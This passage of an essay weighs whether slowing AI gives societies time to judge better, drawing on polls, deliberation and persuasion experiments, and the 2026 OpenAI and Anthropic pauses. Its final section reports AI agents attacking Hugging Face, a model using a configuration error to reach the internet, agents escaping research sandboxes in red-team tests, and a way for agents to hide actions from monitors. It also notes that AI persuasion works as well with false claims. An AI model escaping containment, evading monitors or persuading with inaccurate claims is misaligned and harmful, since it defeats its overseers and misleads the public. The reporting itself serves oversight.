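American opinion on the speed of AI has been fairly steady. As early as 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a poll by YouGov (2026) that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly".

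The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Russian news agency Interfax reports in *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* (2026) that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Its headline means "Most Americans favour slowing AI development", which is a stronger claim than the answers support. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a law to slow it, for example because they expect the law to fail or to help China.

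Polls about policy also find support for restraint, but the answers depend on the alternatives offered. In December 2025, 1,001 registered voters had to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. This wording lets people endorse caution without saying what they would give up for it, and a careful approach could mean much less than a slowdown. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a stronger measure. In this survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, just under two thirds backed a pause until developers could prove their systems safe.

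A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, shows how these preferences can conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and that the common preference was to slow it down. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. An American slowdown could satisfy both wishes only if China slowed down too or was already well behind.

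### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Elections provide different evidence from surveys because voters decide on actual rules. On 3 November 2026, people in ten American states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40. *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) cites a consultancy that counted at least 45 measures.

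Many of the successful measures were milder than a ban or halt on construction, though Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes every measure that passed as one or the other. The National Law Review notes that several apply only to large facilities, typically those drawing more than 25 megawatts, or only for a short time, such as 180 days. Others give residents a say in major projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes one of the strictest measures, a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

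Ohio had more of these measures than any other state. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Trenton banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote and Perry approved restrictions with 87%. Residents complained mostly about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. Most projects that already had permits will go ahead.

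The only exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where roughly three quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow such projects. Thornton and Ford report that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and that the town stood to lose tax revenue if the developer withdrew its site from the municipality. The man who led the campaign for the measure said "even I would've voted no", given how the town had worded it on the ballot.

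The votes are good evidence that residents want control over what companies build near them, but much weaker evidence about how fast they want frontier AI to develop. The publisher of Littlejohn's essay, in a note, treats the results as a sign that voters want AI to slow down. Some may, but a person can vote against a data centre next door and be content for a company to build it in another state. Nearly everyone's complaints about bills, water and noise would be the same if the building stored films instead of training AI.

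### Which reasons concern quality

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about specific dangers as AI grows. The table gives the share who saw a high risk of each, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Danger | Share who see a high risk | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Safety |
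| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Quality |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Quality |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | Quality |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% | Survival |

About twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs or independent judgement as saw a high risk of extinction. The public therefore seems to worry about the quality of a future in which humanity survives at least as much as about survival. The September poll by the Associated Press and NORC also suggests this. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

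Littlejohn makes the quality argument directly. He wants to slow AI partly because nobody is sure how the models will behave, but more because nobody knows how society will respond to them. Some opponents of data centres have a related concern. Capital B connects the votes to a long campaign by Black environmental groups, who want a real say in what gets built in their communities as well as protection from pollution. That kind of influence could matter for F if people kept it until lock-in, whereas lower electricity bills would probably make little difference to the long-run future.

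People's wishes count directly if the standard for a good future is what people now want. Wide support could also make a slowdown last longer, because a government would find it harder to abandon. But wanting a slowdown is not evidence that it would achieve anything. Someone who fears for their job may be right about the danger and still gain nothing from a delay in which no one retrains workers or changes the tax system. The polls asked about the speed of AI development and its dangers, but few asked what governments should do with the extra years.

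Voters who supported restrictions on new data centres to limit the power of large technology companies may have strengthened the companies that built first. According to the National Law Review, existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, because their owners will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

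## Experiments on whether deliberation and reflection improve judgement

The case for extra time assumes that people judge better after they deliberate. To test this, researchers need a comparison group that does not deliberate. They also need a sign of improvement other than a change of opinion, because a person can think hard about a question and end up with a worse answer. Such signs include more accurate knowledge and judgement that no longer depends on irrelevant details, such as the order in which a person hears two cases.

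### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample of the public before and after it discusses an issue with balanced information. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the participants with 844 voters who only answered the surveys.

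Participants received arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, and experts with opposing views had checked those arguments. They talked in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and then questioned panels of experts who disagreed. They gave their final answers in confidence and never voted in front of their group, so they had less reason to go along with the others.

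Republicans and Democrats began sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. They moved closer together on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the shifts as statistically significant. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
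| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The comparison group hardly changed. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points on a 100-point scale among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Those who started with the most extreme positions warmed the most.

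Opinion moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so a general political bias in the materials probably doesn't explain the shifts. But parties can move closer together without either being right. On refugees, for example, both parties moved towards opposing cuts, and Republicans moved much further than Democrats. Someone who favours the cuts would say that both parties' judgement got worse. The participants also learned more about the issues, which is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on which policy is best.

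Information alone probably did not cause these changes. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. If the same holds for AI policy, giving the public more years to read about AI would achieve much less than organising discussions.

### What lasted for a year

Most of the changes in policy views had faded by July 2020, ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one liberal-to-conservative score. The participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and the remaining difference from the comparison group "appear[s] to wash out". The participants had returned to their usual friends and news sources during an especially hostile election campaign.

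Other effects lasted longer. After ten months, participants were more likely than the comparison group to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although the weekend had not covered this and they had shown no such gain immediately afterwards. They were also more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to follow the campaign closely.

Participants differed most from the comparison group in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants but by only 3.8 points in the comparison group. If everyone had chosen one of the two, Biden's share would have been about 12 points higher among participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute about 2 points of extra support for Biden to changes in participants' policy views over the weekend, or about 6 points among people with moderately liberal to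 centrist views, which leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Trump's supporters would not accept a vote for Biden as a sign of good judgement, so a fairer test is whether people vote for the candidate closer to their own policy views. Participants did this more consistently than the comparison group. By that standard, the weekend seems to have improved their judgement as voters, even though most of their new opinions did not last.

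Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is still a sound way to consult the public even if participants' opinions later fade, because a government can act on those opinions while the arguments are fresh. The timing of deliberation could therefore matter more than the length of a slowdown. A public debate in 2027 might do little to improve a decision about superintelligence in 2037, unless people repeated the debate or wrote its conclusions into law. A well-organised assembly held just before the decision could need only a few months.

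Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant shifts towards agreement between the parties in a later poll on elections and Supreme Court reform. In another poll, in July 2024, more than 400 young voters discussed subjects including climate change and social media regulation. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two follow-up surveys of this group, which can help show whether the fading after 2019 was typical.

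People have also deliberated about AI itself. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen citizens to advise on the EU's approach to AI. Such exercises show that ordinary people can discuss a technical subject and agree on recommendations. But the recommendations don't show whether discussion improved the participants' judgement, and neither group had to decide about superintelligence.

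### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Moral reflection is harder to test than political deliberation because people rarely agree on what counts as a better moral view. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) chose to study eating factory-farmed meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think that eating less is at least morally good, even if they disagree about whether it is a duty. Meat purchases are also easy to count.

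The trial involved 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video. The others did the same with material about giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

| Measure | Meat ethics class | Charity class |
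|---|---|---|
| Students who later called eating factory-farmed meat unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| The same, after the class | 45% | 52% |

The fall in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks and came from many students buying somewhat less. Only one student clearly appeared to have become a vegetarian. Before the trial, Schwitzgebel predicted that the class would have no detectable effect on purchases, while Cokelet and Singer expected it to reduce them. Their disagreement makes the result more convincing, because at least one of them had no wish to find an effect.

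However, assignment to the two groups was not fully random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for one restaurant. In each group, about 10% of the students who used them bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, so the class had no visible effect on these purchases. This is a weak test because only a third of students used their vouchers.

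Students who called factory-farmed meat unethical also bought only slightly less of it than others, with a correlation of −0.13. If moral argument had changed their behaviour by changing their beliefs, the link would probably be stronger. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that the example of vegetarian classmates and teaching assistants mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors think reason may have played a larger part. In the same article, a researcher named Strohminger thinks another nudge might reverse the effect.

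The charity class suggests that moral teaching does not always work. Students who had read that spending on luxuries is wrong were slightly less inclined to avoid such spending than students who had discussed eating meat. They may have resented the argument, or realised how much they would have to give up if they accepted it.

The finding about meat has held up in further work. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports a follow-up with 730 students, half of whom also saw a video with footage of factory farms. In a separate randomised trial, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk mainly about meat, climate and health, and reported in 2023 that the resulting fall in meat purchases had lasted three years. A short lesson can therefore have a lasting effect, at least on a simple choice that people make every day.

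Still, these trials are better evidence about teaching than about open reflection. The students read an article arguing one side of the question, although they also discussed objections to it. A class that assigned an article for the other side might have led them to buy more meat. If a slowdown left moral education to the people most eager to provide it, the public could become more confident in those people's beliefs.

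### Whether ethicists do better

Professional ethicists spend years on moral questions, so they offer some evidence about what long reflection does to individuals. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared American ethics professors with other professors on behaviour such as voting, answering students' emails and eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise this research as showing that ethicists behave no better than others of similar social background.

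In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists did not report eating detectably less of it. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They also found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most issues, but the ethicists in this sample did report eating less meat.

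People are not randomly assigned to become ethicists, so those who become ethicists might have behaved worse without their training. Their behaviour might also have finished changing while they were students. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that ethicists follow the habits of the people around them even after their opinions change. If so, reflection by a few experts would do little to improve conduct unless it also changed what their society considers normal.

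Order effects are a stricter test of judgement because they do not require agreement about the right answer. If a philosopher judges two moral cases equivalent when reading them in one order but not in the other, at least one of those judgements is a mistake. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one.

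The order of the cases influenced the philosophers as much as it influenced the other academics. So did the wording of a separate question about a disease, which described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways to describe the case, but this did not reduce either effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less affected.

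This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that more time improves moral judgement. But it concerns short delays and artificial puzzles, and each philosopher answered alone. Colleagues who had read the cases in a different order could have pointed out the inconsistency, which is an argument for using extra time to bring together people with different starting points.

### AI as a mediator

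AI could let far more people take part in such discussions. The best-known early test is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. One model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement likely to have the widest support, then revises it in response to the members' criticisms.

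More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected criticism from people in the minority as well as the majority's opinion.

However, the system looks for statements that people will endorse and does not check whether they are true. A group that shares a false belief could therefore reach agreement more easily without correcting it. This kind of mediator may be most useful for the moral bargains that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for.

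In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on one another's ideas for the city's future. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. This shows that a city can consult thousands of its residents cheaply, but voting on short proposals involves much less deliberation than the weekend of discussion in Dallas.

Automated moderators can also run video discussions, so organisers don't need to hire a person for every group. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* examines whether such technology could make voters more deliberative, using an experiment with a follow-up a year later at the US midterm elections. If AI allowed millions of people to deliberate during a month of slowdown instead of hundreds, that month could be much more valuable. But this assumes that the AI systems involved would help people think rather than persuade them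 of a particular view.

### AI as a persuader

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how persuasive AI is, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

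The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinion compared with an unrelated conversation, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuader | Change in opinion | Additional change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
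| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. No individual persuader clearly did better than the AI. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

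The AI systems won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, whereas elite debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and reply length, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This could have been a form of education if the claims had been reliable, but inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, and their suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. A public that felt better informed after years of talking to AI systems could therefore be mistaken. This is also a reason to measure knowledge directly in deliberation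 experiments rather than ask participants whether they learned something.

The effects faded, as they did after America in One Room. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but this advantage was undetectable four and a half months later.

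A small lasting effect could still matter because people may talk to AI systems every day. If each conversation left the same lasting change of 1.9 points, seven would add up to the immediate effect of one. Nobody knows whether the effects add up this way. Later conversations might have less effect, or a rival's AI might cancel out the change.

The effects may also be weaker outside the experiments. The participants were paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, whereas someone who wants to persuade the public must first get its attention. People may also trust friends, doctors or local leaders more than an AI system. The AI systems in the experiments were instructed to persuade, but a system instructed to present the best arguments on both sides could use the same command of information to help people reflect.

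Who gives those instructions therefore matters a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A slowdown that stopped the training of stronger models but left existing ones in use would not remove this danger, because existing models are already more persuasive than experts. The added years could then shift people's views toward what the companies or their most powerful customers wanted them to think.

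The experiment with the slower AI suggests that an assembly could make an AI adviser less persuasive by limiting how much and how fast it writes, or by requiring a break for fact-checking before anyone answers. With these limits, the AI would still be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, so the assembly would also need advisers that argue for different sides.

### A trial closer to the question

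These experiments followed individuals or small groups for a few weeks to a year, or three years for Jalil's students. Nobody has shown that a whole society reaches better values after a decade of deliberation. Participants' changes of opinion faded after America in One Room, but that doesn't prove a whole society couldn't reach better values, because the participants returned to a society that had not deliberated with them. Their new views might have lasted longer if their friends and local journalists had gone through the same process.

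A better trial would randomly assign whole towns either to hold assemblies every few months for five years or to carry on as usual. Researchers would survey residents who never attended as well as those who did, to see whether better judgement spreads. Some of the towns with assemblies could use AI mediators and others only human ones.

The organisers would have to say beforehand what would count as improvement. They could test whether residents knew more and predicted the effects of local policies more accurately, and whether their moral judgements still depended on the order or wording of the questions. They could also include questions about digital minds, on which few people have settled views. If towns with opposed political leanings independently reached similar answers, that would be some evidence that the arguments, rather than local pressure, had produced those answers, although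 all the towns could have made the same error.

The trial would also have to separate time from discussion, because a slowdown guarantees only time. One set of assemblies could discuss a question for 20 hours in one week and then decide, while another could spread the same 20 hours over a year. If the slower assemblies judged no better, that would favour a short delay with intensive deliberation over a long delay.

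Such a trial would need to be large. To detect a lasting difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale, about the size of the AI effect after ten months, researchers would need about 2,450 people per group at the final survey, assuming individual answers had a standard deviation of 25. If half the participants dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 4,900 per group. It would need still more because residents of the same town influence one another. A government could afford this, but the results would take at least five years, which is longer than many proposed slowdowns would last.

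## What was done with the time gained in the slowdowns of 2026

No government has run a trial to test whether extra time improves the future, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their own work in 2026. Although they did so for safety rather than as a test, their slowdowns provide a small record of what people did with the extra time.

### How long each slowdown lasted

| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Status at the start of December 2026 |
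|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear for the tests |
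| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |

OpenAI's first slowdown followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It then checked each kind of work separately before resuming it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI later stressed that it had not halted all research.

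On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The security upgrades it had made after the July attack had proved insufficient, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

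Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The delay did not follow an incident. Mynavi News' Japanese report, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), adds that small research projects continue and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security are not good enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a pause in general releases, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing new models in recent months.

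These slowdowns gained very little time. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run gains two or three days. At that rate, it would take 120 to 180 such delays to gain a year.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards may slow the company down for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. With a fixed supply of computing power, OpenAI could run about 17% less of that activity, and research that depended entirely on such activity would lose about two months a year.

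### Where the companies spent the time

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down would be pointless unless companies used the time well. According to NDTV Profit, he proposed four uses: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and better testing. Operational excellence means fixing weaknesses in areas such as monitoring, data management and sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies run risky models. He wrote only one sentence about public deliberation.

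The table compares his four uses with what the companies reported doing. OpenAI did some of this work before his essay appeared, so the table does not show whether the company kept a promise.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operational excellence | Isolated risky work from the internet and expanded monitoring | Built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues |
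| Alignment | Improved the reward systems that discourage unsafe behaviour | Revised its training environments and pretraining data |
| Interpretability | Used detectors that inspect a model's internal activity | Began checking whether new algorithms would make models harder to monitor |
| Testing | Ran smaller training runs first and had AI agents attack its defences | Began working with embedded evaluators |

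Much of the work at both companies went into security. OpenAI's detectors now check a model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the detectors first flagged it.

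The monitors also examine what models write while they reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this text does not always reveal a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company trains its models in a way meant to limit this problem. Better interpretability would reduce the need to trust the text, but interpretability research is slow and unlikely to make much progress during a two-week pause.

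Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work over several months and is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. These moves could matter more than the six weeks gained. If 100 people stay in their new roles for a year, they will do 100 person-years of safety and security work, compared with about 12 if they return after six weeks.

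During OpenAI's September pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research environments and found several ways to reach the live internet. They also helped find a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and its developers have since released a fix. So 11 days were enough to find and fix serious problems, and people outside OpenAI benefited too. But the agents found routes that the August improvements had left open, which suggests the first pause was too short even for its own purpose.

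Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the safety organisation Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

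Some of this work could improve the quality of the futures in which humanity survives, though neither company describes any of it that way. Anthropic's restricted clusters make it harder for a government or criminal group to steal a model and use it to gain power. But they may also let fewer employees see how the company uses its strongest models, which would make it easier for an insider to misuse them. Independent evaluators could reduce that danger if they had enough access. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

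### Amodei's two essays

In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that badly aligned agents can cooperate in dangerous ways. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

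The essay proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The most modest of the international agreements Amodei considers would ban dangerous uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons. More ambitious ones would require safety assessments before release, limit AI's ability to improve itself, or restrict the general pace of development.

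His essay of 30 November turns to legislation and sets out five principles.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and publish serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed organisation tests models, and regulators can block those with unacceptable risks |
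| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get employee-like access to check safety work |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model cannot help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator decides |
| Pacing | A model that reaches a set level of capability must meet matching safety standards before training or deployment can continue |

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the speed limit. During those two weeks, once it has cleared a new model for internal use, it can use the model for security and safety research but not to make later models more capable. The rule is a small example of what Ord calls differential progress.

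None of the five principles gives the public a procedure for deciding what AI is for, but some of Amodei's proposals could help indirectly. Voters and legislators would know more if companies had to report serious incidents publicly. Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he does not want companies that comply with it to be shielded from lawsuits. States could then keep experimenting with stricter rules, and courts could keep learning from actual harms. However, the power to extend a waiting period could lead to entrenchment if a government used it to favour certain companies.

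Mowshowitz supports the proposals on state law and lawsuits but doubts that risk assessments will restrain companies that don't take them seriously. He notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building AI first counts only against a pause that leaves out China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country. The answer matters for the quality of the future because a worldwide pause could last long enough for new laws to pass and perhaps for moral views to change.

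### Limits on superintelligence relative to people

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

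Their second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. To pass the first one, a company would have to show that people could still monitor its model.

Perplexity can rank models, but it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds human intelligence. Language models already predict text better than people do, yet they still make mistakes that few people would make. A limit relative to human intelligence would require another measure, and OpenAI proposes using additional evaluations.

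The post comes closer than Amodei's essays to addressing the quality of the future. Even if superintelligence were safe, people would still have to decide how much of the future to shape themselves. Someone who values human agency highly might accept slower medical progress to keep it, while someone who cares mainly about impartial welfare might not. Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" this question. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will have to decide soon, but neither statement proposes a vote, an assembly or a date.

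### What happened in politics

Employees of AI companies made the most direct appeal for a slowdown. More than 1,100 of them, including Amodei and several chief scientists and company founders, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics called the letter naive about China or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Others asked why the companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. In the newsletter's view, these criticisms have merit, but the debate itself is a hopeful sign.

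At least one person who responded to the letter was worried about the quality of the future as well as survival. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, and gives another 30% to futures that contain some good things but are worth less than 5% of a truly great one. If extinction counts as zero, those poor futures lower expected value by at least 28.5 percentage points, compared with 40 points for the worse outcomes.

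The letter's signatories were asking for a slowdown, and their letter did not result from one. They had the same reasons as Amodei to be alarmed, and employees can sign a letter whether or not their company has paused its training runs.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government accepted the idea of slowing down. President Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the appeals "fearmongering". But on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. The announcement came during OpenAI's second pause, but the summit did not depend on the pause, and a channel for reporting incidents is a more natural response to the incidents than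 to the pause.

Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The briefing followed a summer of attacks by AI agents and came three days into the same pause, though OpenAI had kept training its models.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei regards it as support for measures similar to embedded evaluators. His November proposals go further and would be compulsory. The accord is consistent with the government's aim of making companies safer without slowing them down, so it is hard to attribute to the pauses.

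The pauses more plausibly affected what companies ask lawmakers to do. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* calls for changes to California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just expanded this kind of monitoring itself. Altman and Brockman also cite the "real competitive cost" of the September pause when they argue for shared standards. Slowing down unilaterally gave OpenAI a practical reason to want rules that would bind its rivals.

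Without such rules, competition limits how far companies can slow down. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by all the leading American companies would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Competition would limit a joint slowdown with China less, but the two governments have not agreed to one.

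### Why these cases are a weak test of quality

The same incidents caused both the pauses and much of the political activity, so their timing does not show that the pauses led to the activity. A better comparison would be a similar attack after which a company published everything it knew but kept training. If the political response were the same, the pause would have added nothing to it. No such case exists, but the response in 2026 came so quickly after the attack that two weeks of slower training probably made little difference to it.

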